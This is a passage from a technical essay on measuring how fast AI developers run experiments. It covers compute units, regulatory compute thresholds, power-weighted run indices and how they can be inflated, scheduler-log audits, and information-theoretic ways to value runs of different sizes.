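The choice of unit also changes how large reinforcement learning looks next to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Reinforcement learning used 9% as many GPU-hours as the 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining run but, by the same rough calculation, only 0.4% as many FLOP. Even if the model generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, the FLOP figure would stay below 1%. A developer that weighted its runs by FLOP would give reinforcement learning experiments very little weight, even though they take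 up a substantial part of its chip time.

GPU-hours have a weakness here as well, because they include idle time, and the training chips spent about 75% of the time waiting for new attempts. This may partly explain why *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, puts inference compute at about 14 times training compute, while the ledger's ratio in GPU-hours is 2.5. Counting only the hours when the training chips were busy would raise the ledger's ratio to about 10.

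Some methods generate far more text than they train on. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest concepts that help a larger model, whose parameters stay fixed, solve problems. For each problem, the larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge model makes 1,024 assessments to score eight sets of suggestions before the small model's parameters change. At the average text lengths in the paper, writing the answers takes over 100 times as many FLOP as training on the eight sets of suggestions. Applying the usual formula to the small model would leave out almost all of the compute.

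Evaluation-only runs have no training tokens, so the training formula gives them a size of zero. An analyst can instead count 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. If a model with 32 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens on each of 1,000 problems, the evaluation takes 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly as much as training the 124-million-parameter model in the earlier example.

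The same formula applies to jobs that generate synthetic data. The main risk is double counting, since many experiments may use one dataset. If an analyst added the compute used to generate a dataset to each of 20 experiments, the index would count that compute 20 times. Logging the generation job as a separate run avoids this.

Planned settings alone give the wrong size for interrupted runs. Suppose a run is due to process 100 billion tokens, crashes at 60 billion and restarts from a copy saved at 50 billion. By the end, the chips have processed 110 billion tokens, and a log with a separate entry for each launch shows two runs. If a researcher instead stops the run at 30 billion because the new method is clearly doing worse, the planned settings overstate its size more than threefold. Recording the tokens each job actually processed solves both problems. The log should also include the reason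 each job ended, because a researcher learns something from stopping a run that is doing worse but little from a crash caused by a typing error.

### Which compute counts under official rules

Laws that set compute thresholds need rules for which compute to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even if some of that data is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

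Developers need not count evaluations or compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training or failed experiments in generating data. This second exclusion seems to cover an ablation that persuades researchers to drop a component, even though it shaped the final model.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention preparatory experiments, discarded runs, evaluations or synthetic data. On the most natural reading, separate experiments don't count, but it is less clear how to count the repeated part of a run that crashed and restarted. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to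 the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

These rules would leave out most of the work that a throughput index is meant to measure, so two models could have the same legal compute total even if one needed ten times as much experimentation. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2% of Olmo 3's 8.3 million H100 hours to development, which includes failed runs, ablations and searches for good settings. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 90% for every later stage. Total compute was thus 5.6 times that of the final runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had estimated this ratio at 1.2 to 4 for frontier models, with a median of 2.2.

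Regulators have reason to use the narrower count because they want to predict what one model can do. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches of development because those branches contribute more to general progress in the field than to a particular model. Casper and colleagues would instead count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, except for work that only reduces risks to society. They worry that developers could otherwise stay below a threshold by leaving out large parts of a project. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 omitted the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that helped train V3.

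Casper and colleagues also want developers to file a report listing the purpose, compute and cost of each activity. Such a report would be much more useful for measuring research throughput than a single total for each model.

### Size relative to the frontier

All the units so far measure a run on its own. An analyst can also compare it with the largest training run of its time:

relative size = FLOP of the run ÷ FLOP of the current frontier run

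Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At 4.5 times a year, a test at 1% of frontier scale would need about 20 times as much compute after two years. If a developer ran the same number of these tests in both years, its throughput would rise about twentyfold measured in total FLOP but stay the same if each test were measured relative to the frontier. The relative measure is more sensible if the tests play the same role in preparing the next model.

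The drawback of measuring runs relative to the frontier is that the same run counts for less every year. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP uses 0.1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the frontier grew 4.5 times a year, that run would be 0.022% of frontier scale after one year and 0.005% after two, yet it might answer the same question just as well. The speedrun that introduced the Muon optimizer was already tiny by frontier standards, and counting it for less each year would not reflect any loss in what researchers learned from it.

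The denominator is also hard to determine, since few developers publish it and an analyst has to choose between the developer's own largest run and the industry's. If the analyst uses the developer's own and the developer then completes a run three times as large as its previous record, later experiments that use the same compute as earlier ones will have a relative size two-thirds smaller.

A smooth trend would avoid such jumps, but its slope may change. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, and growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster. The weight of an unchanged run would then fall more slowly. A developer can recalculate relative sizes with a different denominator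 only if it has logged either the absolute FLOP of each run or the original denominator alongside the percentages.

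## Formulas for weighting runs, with a worked example

Once every run in a log has a size in the same unit, an analyst still has to turn those sizes into one number for each period. AI developers have no standard formula for doing so. A simple family of formulas raises each run's compute to a power and then adds up the results:

I(α) = Σ cᵢ^α = c₁^α + c₂^α + … + cₙ^α

Here cᵢ is the compute of run i, n is the number of runs, and α is the weighting exponent, usually between 0 and 1. With α = 0, every run counts as one, so I(0) is the raw count. With α = 1, each run counts in proportion to its compute, so I(1) is total compute. With α = ½, a run counts in proportion to the square root of its compute, so a run 100 times as large as another counts 10 times as much. The measured speedup is I(α) for a period after AI adoption divided by I(α) for a period of the same length before it.

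The exponent matters a great deal on real clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of logs from Shanghai AI Laboratory. On one of the lab's two clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. The middle column below is a rough calculation that assumes all jobs of the same type used the same amount of GPU time.

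| Type of job | Raw count (α = 0) | Square root (α = ½) | GPU time (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.2% | about 57% | 94.0% |
| Evaluation | 92.9% | about 28% | 0.8% |
| Other | 3.9% | about 15% | 5.2% |

If this laboratory doubled its evaluation jobs and changed nothing else, its raw count would rise by 93%, its square-root index by about 28% and its total compute by less than 1%.

### Logarithms, thresholds and size bands

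Three other approaches don't belong to the α family. The first gives each run a logarithmic weight:

L = Σ log₁₀(1 + cᵢ)

A run of 9 GPU-hours counts as 1, a run of 99 as 2 and a run of 999 as 3. Adding 1 to the GPU-hours before taking the logarithm keeps the weight positive for runs of less than one GPU-hour.

An analyst can also set a minimum size, T, and count only the runs that reach it. Supercomputing centres already use such thresholds, though they usually add up the machine time of the large jobs instead of counting them. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in the United States defines a "capability job" as one that uses at least 20% of a system's nodes (a node is one server). These jobs used 57.55% of the node-hours on its Frontier supercomputer in 2024, against a target of 35%. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), also in the United States,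 sets its threshold at a fixed number of nodes. According to its *NUG Metrics 2022*, jobs on more than 1,024 nodes used 35.5% of the time on one part of its Cori supercomputer in the year to September 2022, against a target of 25%. The monthly share ranged from 20.9% to 50.3%, so comparing two single months could have shown the share more than doubling or falling by more than half.

With size bands, the analyst counts the runs in each range of sizes and publishes all the counts. This avoids choosing a weight for small runs relative to large ones, but it doesn't give a single speedup figure.

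### One log, several speedups

A hypothetical team records every run for three months before and three months after adopting AI agents. The agents make it easy to launch very short tests, so the team runs 8,000 more of these tests and four fewer tests of 1,000 GPU-hours each.

| Size of run (GPU-hours) | Runs before | Runs after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8,000 | – |
| 10 | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |
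| 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

For α = ½, the index before is 400 × √10 + 20 × √1,000 + √20,000 ≈ 1,265 + 632 + 141 ≈ 2,039. Afterwards, the short tests contribute 8,000 × √1 = 8,000 by themselves, and the total is 9,912. The other formulas work in the same way:

| Formula | Before | After | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count (α = 0) | 421 | 8,417 | 20.0 |
| log₁₀(1 + c) | 481 | 2,877 | 6.0 |
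| Square root (α = ½) | 2,039 | 9,912 | 4.9 |
| Total compute (α = 1) | 44,000 | 48,000 | 1.09 |
| Runs of at least 1,000 GPU-hours | 21 | 17 | 0.81 |

Depending on α, the same log can yield a twentyfold speedup, a slowdown of a fifth, or almost anything in between. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 8,000 short tests, which use 17% of the compute in the second period but make up 81% of the square-root index. The measured speedup falls quickly as α rises, from 10.5 at α = ¼ to 2.0 at α = ¾.

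Logarithmic weights give a higher speedup than square-root weights because they increase more slowly with run size. A run of 1,000 GPU-hours counts about 10 times as much as a one-hour run under the logarithm and about 32 times as much under the square root, so the team loses less under the logarithm by dropping four large tests.

The speedup measured with a threshold depends on the minimum run size the analyst chooses. It is 20.0 with a minimum of 1 GPU-hour, 0.99 with 10, 0.81 with 1,000 and exactly 1 with 10,000. An analyst who chose the threshold after seeing the log could therefore report a large speedup, no change or a decline.

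Which of these figures is fairest depends, again, on how much the team learned from the short tests.

### Why only power weights ignore the unit

Some formulas can be ruled out on mathematical grounds alone. The logarithmic index is one, because its speedup depends on the unit of compute. If the invented team recorded its runs in GPU-minutes instead of GPU-hours, every size would be 60 times as large for the same work. The ratios for the α family would not change, but the logarithmic index's speedup would rise from 6.0 to 12.8. In GPU-days it would be 2.4. The speedup approaches the raw count's 20.0 as the unit shrinks, because the added 1 becomes negligible and all runs have nearly the same logarithm. It approaches total compute's 1.09 as the unit grows, because log(1 + c) becomes almost proportional to c. An analyst could therefore get any speedup between 1.09 and 20.0 by choosing the unit.

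Among formulas that add up a weight for each run, only powers avoid this problem. To prove it, let w(c) be the weight of a run of size c, and assume that w is positive and continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. A new unit multiplies every size by the same factor, λ. The speedup has to stay the same for every possible pair of logs, including a pair in which each log contains one run. If the run before has size 1 and the run after has size a, then:

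w(λa) ÷ w(λ) = w(a) ÷ w(1)

Let v(c) = w(c) ÷ w(1), which is the weight of a run relative to a run of size 1. The condition becomes:

v(λa) = v(λ) × v(a)

Multiplying run sizes must therefore multiply their weights. If a run of 10 units counts twice as much as a run of one unit, a run of 100 must count four times as much as the one-unit run, and a run of 1,000 eight times as much. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Let v(c) be the weight of a run of c units, and let f(x) = ln v(eˣ). Then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, and the only continuous functions with this property have the form f(x) = αx, so v(c) = c^α. In the example above, α is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

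Conversely, with power weights, changing the unit multiplies I(α) by λ^α in both periods, so the ratio between the periods stays the same.

An analyst who prefers logarithms can fix a reference size, c₀, and use log(1 + c ÷ c₀), so that the speedup doesn't depend on the unit of compute. If c₀ is one H100-hour, it becomes 60 H100-minutes when the unit changes, and c ÷ c₀ stays the same. A threshold, T, works the same way. Power weights need only α, but these two methods require the analyst to choose c₀ or T, and the example shows how much the speedup depends on that choice.

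The proof covers only changes of unit that multiply every run by the same factor. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP multiplies runs by different factors, because some runs keep their chips busier than others. The factor also doesn't cancel if the unit changes between the two periods. This happens in effect when a team logs plain GPU-hours and moves to faster chips. If the new chips are three times as fast, I(α) for the same runs is divided by 3^α, which is 1 for the raw count, 1.7 for square roots and 3 for total compute.

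### Splitting a job into several

A good index should also give the same result however a team divides its work into jobs. Suppose a team splits a run of size c into k equal jobs, each of size c ÷ k. Their combined weight is:

k × (c ÷ k)^α = k^(1−α) × c^α

Splitting a run of compute c into k equal runs, where k is greater than 1, changes its total weight from c^α to k(c/k)^α = k^(1−α)c^α. The weight stays the same only if α is 1. Splitting raises the index if α is less than 1 and lowers it if α is greater than 1, in which case a team could raise the index by merging jobs.

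Weights outside the α family don't solve the problem of splitting runs. If splitting a run into parts of sizes a and b must never change the index, then w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b) for all a and b. This is the equation f had to satisfy in the previous proof, and its only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero. So w(c) must be proportional to c, which makes the index total compute multiplied by a constant.

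That solution defeats much of the purpose of the index, because total compute can be the same in a quarter with one giant run and a quarter with thousands of careful tests. But any index that depends on how a team divides its compute among experiments will also change when the team splits one experiment into several jobs, unless the log identifies which jobs belong together.

The same algebra shows what happens when a team spends a fixed budget on more, smaller experiments. If it divides a budget B equally among n runs, each has size B ÷ n, and:

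I(α) = n × (B ÷ n)^α = n^(1−α) × B^α

If a team splits the same budget into k times as many runs, the index is k^(1−α) times as high. Ten times as many runs multiply the raw count by 10, the square-root index by 3.2, and an index with α = ¾ by 1.8. A hundred times as many multiply the square-root index by 10. At any exponent well below 1, a team can report a large speedup by making its runs smaller, without using more GPU-hours.

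If a developer publishes only its number of runs, n, and its total compute, B, outsiders can calculate an upper limit on the index as n^(1−α) × B^α. This is the index's value when all runs are equally large, which is when it is highest for exponents between 0 and 1. The limit can be far above the true value. For the invented team's first period, it is about 4,300 at α = ½, more than twice the true index of 2,039.

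### Ways to inflate each index

Developers may want to show investors that AI is speeding up their research, or show regulators that it isn't. Splitting runs is the easiest way to inflate an index with a low exponent, because it takes little beyond the time to start extra jobs.

Runs also get split into several jobs without any intention to mislead. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta where no job may last longer than seven days. A ten-week training run therefore appears in the scheduler's records as at least ten jobs. If the ten jobs were equally large, the run would count about 3.2 times as much as it should in a square-root index. The scheduler may also interrupt a job after two hours to make room for one with higher priority. In one extreme case, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed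 and went back into the queue 35 times, and its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times.

Padding means making a run larger than it needs to be to answer its question, for example by training for longer or leaving the chips occupied after the work is done. If a team pads every run to m times its former size, the index rises by a factor of m^α, so doubling every run raises the square-root index by 41%. The same padding multiplies total compute by m and leaves the raw count unchanged.

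No exponent α protects the index against both splitting and padding. Splitting every job into k parts multiplies the index by k^(1−α), and padding every job m-fold multiplies it by m^α, so raising α reduces the gain from splitting but increases the gain from padding. Unlike splitting, however, padding uses extra chips that other researchers need, so an index with a high exponent is harder to inflate in practice.

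A threshold creates a different incentive, to make jobs just large enough to qualify. Berkowitz (2017), in *METAQ*, reports that NERSC gave a 40% discount to jobs on more than 683 nodes of its Edison supercomputer. Jobs on more than 3,750 nodes of Titan, at Oak Ridge, moved up the queue. Many particle physics calculations need only 8 or 32 nodes at a time, so users bundled small tasks into one large job, and Berkowitz wrote software to help them do it. On Titan, 469 eight-node tasks would have been enough to qualify.

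Bundling can also pad a job by accident. Starting many similar tasks together and waiting for all of them to finish often wasted about 25% of the machine time, because some tasks took longer than others. Berkowitz's software cut the waste to about 5% by starting new tasks on nodes as they became free. The Next Platform's *Increasing HPC Utilization with Meta-Queues* warned that some might see bundling as gaming the system, particularly if it delayed jobs that really needed thousands of nodes at once.

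The invented team could reverse the result by bundling its tests. In the second period, it could pack its 8,000 one-hour tests into eight jobs of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and its 400 ten-hour tests into four more. This would raise the number of jobs of at least 1,000 GPU-hours from 17 to 29. Because the first period had 21 such jobs, the team would show a speedup of 1.38 instead of a slowdown to 0.81, even though it had done the same work.

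Ordinary changes in a cluster's rules can have similar effects. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that 95% of jobs on one GPU cluster requested a single GPU. Jobs that needed several GPUs waited much longer on average, which may have encouraged users to submit small jobs. If a developer shortened the queue for large jobs between two periods, run sizes could change even if AI had no effect on research.

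### What scheduler logs can catch

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, records each job's GPU-hours. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, it also records the submission time, the working directory and whether the job finished, failed or was cancelled. An auditor can use these records without relying on the researcher's description of the job.

The same records help reassemble split runs. Meta's scheduler keeps the original job number when it restarts a job after a hardware failure, so those pieces are easy to combine. Kokolis and colleagues also group jobs with different numbers into a single "job run" if they belong to the same training task. An index should use these combined runs and count all the compute in each, including any repeated work.

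Sweeps are harder to recognise, because each job in a sweep is a separate run. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) shows that many of them can be identified from logs. Its analysis covered 51,338 jobs over two months on a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, and looked for batches of single-GPU jobs with very similar names and close submission times. In interviews with 11 of the most active users, seven said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive single-GPU training, and four of those seven put the share above 95%. A developer could try to hide its sweeps by varying the names and submission times, so an auditor should also compare the code and settings.

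To weight bundled runs individually, an index needs records from inside the job. Berkowitz distinguishes a job, which is an allocation of machines from the scheduler, from a task, which is a piece of work the user wants done. The scheduler tracks only jobs, but Berkowitz's software logs each task separately and can label it by project. An index that used such task records would give the 8,000 one-hour tests the same weight whether or not they were bundled.

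Padding is difficult to prove. Hardware monitors show how busy the chips were, but low use is normal for some honest work. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan while a single project used it to develop medical language models. Median GPU utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes but 23.4% for single-node jobs, probably because many of the single-node jobs prepared data or evaluated models. Low utilisation is therefore suspicious in a large training run but weak evidence of padding in a small job. Monitors would also miss padding in a run that kept its chips fully busy for twice as long as necessary.

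How an index treats unfinished jobs also affects the result. In the Japanese project, failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of GPU time, so leaving them out would cut the raw count by about a sixth and hardly change total compute. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time, so an index that included only completed jobs would omit most of the project's training. Konishi and colleagues explain that users often set a generous maximum length and ended a run once the model stopped improving or the run became unproductive.

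### Fixing the bands in advance

Publishing counts by size band, rather than only a single index, makes several of these tricks visible. If a team splits its large runs, counts fall in the upper bands and rise in the lower ones. If it bundles small runs, the opposite happens.

An analyst who fixes the boundaries before the first period begins can't later choose the ones that give the most impressive result. OLCF's targets work this way. Large jobs must use at least 30% of node-hours in the first calendar year after a new system or upgrade, and 35% in later years. OLCF also breaks down its large-job figures by size. Its threshold for a large job is a share of the machine, so the minimum size grows when the centre installs a larger system. A developer comparing research over several years would have to decide whether its bands should grow in the same way or stay fixed in FLOP or H100-equivalent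 hours.

Ten-fold bands (1 to 10 GPU-hours, 10 to 100, and so on) would suit most logs, with a run on a boundary counted in the upper band. Readers could then estimate the index for any α. If they assumed every run was at the geometric midpoint of its band, their estimate of the square-root index would be off by a factor of at most 1.8. If the developer also published the total compute in each band, readers could use the average run size instead, which would usually give a more accurate estimate.

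Researchers can still size runs just above a boundary, and they tend to choose round numbers anyway. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found jumps in the distribution of job lengths, which suggests that many users rely on the same preset time limits. An auditor could check for an unusual cluster of runs just above a boundary, or recalculate the counts with all boundaries moved by a factor of two.

Comparisons also have to account for a project's stage. In the Japanese cluster, jobs on 17 or more nodes were 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of GPU time, while single-node jobs were 76.9% of all jobs and used 1.8% of GPU time. From mid-February 2025, jobs on 3 to 16 nodes became more common, probably because the project was moving from pretraining to fine-tuning. So band counts from January and March would have differed even if the researchers had worked at the same speed.

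### A comparison with patents

Neither the proofs nor the safeguards determine the right value of α. Economists faced a similar problem with patents. They had long measured innovation by counting patents, even though a few patents are extremely valuable and many are worth almost nothing. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested whether weighting each patent by the number of later patents that cited it gives a better measure.

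The test used 456 US patents on computed tomography (CT) scanners. Nearly half had received no citations from other CT patents, while the first had received 72. Trajtenberg gave each patent a weight of one plus its number of citations. Between 1974 and 1977, the number of patents per year rose 5.5-fold, from 21 to 115, but the weighted count rose only 1.3-fold, from 199 to 260. As with experiments, how much the field seemed to have sped up depended on the choice of weights.

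Trajtenberg then compared both counts with estimates of how much buyers gained from each year's improvements in scanners. An earlier study had made these estimates from the scanners' prices, features and sales. Plain patent counts had almost no correlation with the gains, while weighted counts had a correlation of up to 0.755 for patents held by scanner manufacturers. Plain counts were a good measure of research effort, with a correlation of up to 0.93 with spending on research and development.

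Trajtenberg also raised the number of citations to a power, much as α is applied to compute, and looked for the exponent that fit best. It was 1.3 for the gain to a typical buyer and 1.1 for the total gain to all buyers. These values can't guide the choice of exponent for compute, because a patent's citations reflect what other inventors later did with it, while a run's compute reflects only what researchers put into it. A later run that adopts the change an experiment tested would be a closer equivalent to a citation, and a developer might be able to trace such runs through its code history.

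The fitted exponents are also uncertain, because the study had only ten yearly observations. The highest correlation was 0.813, at an exponent of 1.3. If the observations are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.95. This range includes 0.685, the correlation Trajtenberg found for the same measure with an exponent of 1.

Later studies supported the general approach with more data. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, surveyed the economic value of 964 inventions and found that the more valuable ones had received more citations. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, found that citation-weighted patents tracked the market value of more than 4,800 US manufacturing firms better than plain patent counts, mainly because investors placed a high value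 on firms with very highly cited patents.

Weights for experiments would need a similar test against something other than compute or the number of runs, such as how much each project improved a model or reduced its training cost. Company-wide quarterly totals would give too few observations to distinguish α = ½ from α = ¾. A developer could get more by treating each completed project as one observation, then fit α on some projects and check how well it predicts the results of the others.

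## How much information a run of a given size yields

A developer can fit α to its own projects only after measuring what they achieved. Until then, statistical theory gives some guidance on how much more weight a large run should get than a small one. It treats an experiment as a way to reduce uncertainty about a question, and measures the reduction in bits.

### Expected information gain

The statistician Lindley introduced this approach in 1956 for experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's formula for uncertainty. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

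H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two is 90% likely, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because there is less left to find out.

The information gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Researchers planning an experiment don't know its result yet, so they use the expected information gain, which is the average gain over all the results the experiment might have (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2023).

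Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new component will improve a large model, and a small test gives the right answer 80% of the time. Whatever the result, the researcher is then 80% sure of the answer. The test reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so it yields 0.28 bits of information.

If the researcher was already 90% sure that the component helps, the same test yields only 0.10 bits on average. A negative result would increase the uncertainty by lowering the researcher's confidence from 90% to 69%. But Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design* that the average gain is never negative, and is zero only if the result is unrelated to the question.

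Huan and colleagues also note that the gain doesn't change if researchers convert the quantity of interest to another scale, as long as each value on one scale matches exactly one on the other. A team can therefore express a component's effect as lower error or as compute saved and get the same number of bits.

The information gained from a run depends on which question the team asks. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish the information data provide about a model's parameters from the information they provide about a future outcome. In an example from Huan and colleagues, the best place to put a sensor for finding the source of a drifting substance is far from the best place for predicting its concentration at a particular spot later. Similarly, a small run may provide a lot of information about how a component affects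 small models but little about its effect on the next large one.

### Value of information

Expected information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it could change a decision. Value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, counts only the reductions that could. It is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of deciding without it.

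Suppose that adding the component to the next large model gains $1 million if it helps and loses $1 million if it doesn't. A researcher who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely expects to gain nothing by adding it untested. With the 80% accurate test, the researcher adds it only after a positive result, which happens half the time. The expected gain after a positive result is 0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $1 million = $600,000, so the test is worth half of that, or $300,000.

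The same test is worth nothing to the researcher who is 90% sure the component helps. Even after a negative result, the component is still more likely to help than not, so the researcher adds it either way. A 95% accurate test could change the decision.

| Initial belief that the component helps | Accuracy of the test | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.28 bits | $300,000 |
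| 90% | 80% | 0.10 bits | $0 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.30 bits | $50,000 |

The two tests that yield about 0.3 bits differ sixfold in value.

Information gain is a special case of value of information. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as the value of an experiment to a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. A developer's real payoffs are different and harder to write down, which is one reason to work in bits. But an index based on bits will include results that no decision depended on.

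### A formula for small and large runs

Huan and colleagues give a general formula for the information gain when all quantities follow normal distributions. The version below applies it to runs of different sizes, with invented numbers.

Let θ be a component's true effect in a large model, s its true effect in a small model, and y the effect that a small run measures. Two numbers describe the quality of the small run:

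- ρ is the correlation between θ and s across the components that a team might test.
- r is the reliability of the measurement, meaning the share of the variance in y that comes from real differences in s and not from chance, such as the random seed.

The correlation between s and y is √r. If the chance errors have nothing to do with θ, the correlation between θ and y is ρ√r. Learning y then reduces the variance of θ from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²r). A normal distribution with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so the expected information gain is:

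½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²(1 − ρ²r)) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²r)

Suppose small runs have ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.8. Then ρ²r = 0.648, and one run yields 0.75 bits about the large-scale effect. Repeating the run with new seeds and averaging the results raises r towards 1 but doesn't change ρ. A large run at the scale of interest has ρ = 1, and in this example r = 0.95.

| Evidence | ρ²r | Information about θ | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
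|---|---|---|---|
| One small run | 0.648 | 0.75 bits | 59% |
| 2 small runs | 0.720 | 0.92 bits | 53% |
| 10 small runs | 0.790 | 1.13 bits | 46% |
| Unlimited small runs | 0.810 | 1.20 bits | 44% |
| One large run | 0.950 | 2.16 bits | 22% |

If the small run takes 10 GPU-hours and the large one 1,000, the small run yields about 35 times as much information per GPU-hour. But small runs on the same component can't replace the large one, however many there are, because together they yield at most 1.20 bits. Repeating them measures the small-scale effect more precisely, but that effect only imperfectly predicts the large-scale one.

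A run's information also depends on what the team already knows. Rainforth and colleagues show that the gains from successive experiments add up to the total gain if researchers update all their beliefs along the way. In this example, the two runs together yield 2.22 bits. If the small run comes first, it contributes 0.75 bits and the large run adds 1.47. If the large run comes first, it contributes 2.16 bits and the small run adds only 0.06. Each run's weight would be the same in either order if it were based on compute alone.

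Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement on which measures of information are valid and set out minimum requirements for them. One requirement, as Huan and colleagues explain it, is that a measure must rate experiment A at least as informative as experiment B if researchers could imitate B's results by adding random noise to A's. In the Gaussian example, they could imitate a small run's result by shrinking the large run's result and adding noise, so every valid measure must rank the large run at least as high as the small one.

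The measures can still disagree about how much more informative the large run is. It yields 2.9 times as many bits as the small run, but reduces the variance of θ by only 1.5 times as much. The relative value of the two runs for making decisions depends on what researchers expected beforehand. Suppose they adopt a component whenever they expect it to help, and gain in proportion to its effect. The small run is then worth 83% as much as the large one for a component with an expected effect of zero, but only 23% as much for one with an expected effect two standard deviations below zero, because a weak positive result can't raise such a low expectation above zero.

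### Diminishing returns in a sweep

In a sweep, researchers usually want the best of many settings, not a precise measurement of each. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend that researchers report the expected best result as a function of the number of trials. If the trials are independent random draws, the chance that the best of n scores no higher than v is:

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ

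Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple method, had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. In another test, they compared three ways of representing words. The simplest was best with less than two hours of computing, a more elaborate one was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning the elaborate one was best with ten days. A team that ran too few trials would have picked a method that does worse with more computing.

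Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this way of estimating the curve from a limited number of runs is biased, and derived an unbiased alternative. The following calculation avoids the bias because it assumes the distribution of scores is known.

If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 trials, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. The last 900 trials therefore add only about 0.7 standard deviations, or about 1/190 as much per trial as the first ten. A team that instead divided the 1,000 trials equally among 100 unrelated questions could expect to gain about 1.5 standard deviations on each question.

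No choice of α corrects for this redundancy. All 1,000 runs are the same size, so I(α) is the same whether they belong to one sweep or a hundred. To account for redundancy, an index must group runs into experiments and give each additional run in a sweep less weight.

The same calculation shows why small runs are useful for searching through many ideas, even though each yields at most 1.20 bits. If a team picks the winner of n small runs, that candidate's expected large-scale effect is ρ√r times the expected best of n. With 10,000 GPU-hours, the team in the example could test 10 candidates in large runs or 1,000 in small ones. The winner of the large runs would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at large scale, and the winner of the small runs about 2.6.

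### Dividing information by its cost

Researchers have built this trade-off into software that tunes machine learning models automatically. In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict how other settings would perform, and tries the most promising one next. Programs often choose the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a setting would beat the current best, counting any result that falls short as zero.

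This criterion ignores how long each trial takes. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, therefore divided expected improvement by predicted running time, and noted that money could be used instead. They tested the method on a model for finding patterns in protein and DNA data, with 1,400 possible combinations of settings. Maximising improvement per second took more trials than maximising improvement per trial, but found better settings sooner because it learned to stop training early while exploring the other settings. A version that ran three trials at once was the fastest overall, although it was the least efficient per trial.

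Expected improvement doesn't work well when the cheap trial is a different task from the one that matters. A run on a small dataset can't directly improve the best result on the full dataset, though it may reveal where to look. Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2013), in *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, solved this by choosing the trial with the most information per unit of cost:

score = expected information gain about the best setting for the main task ÷ cost of the trial

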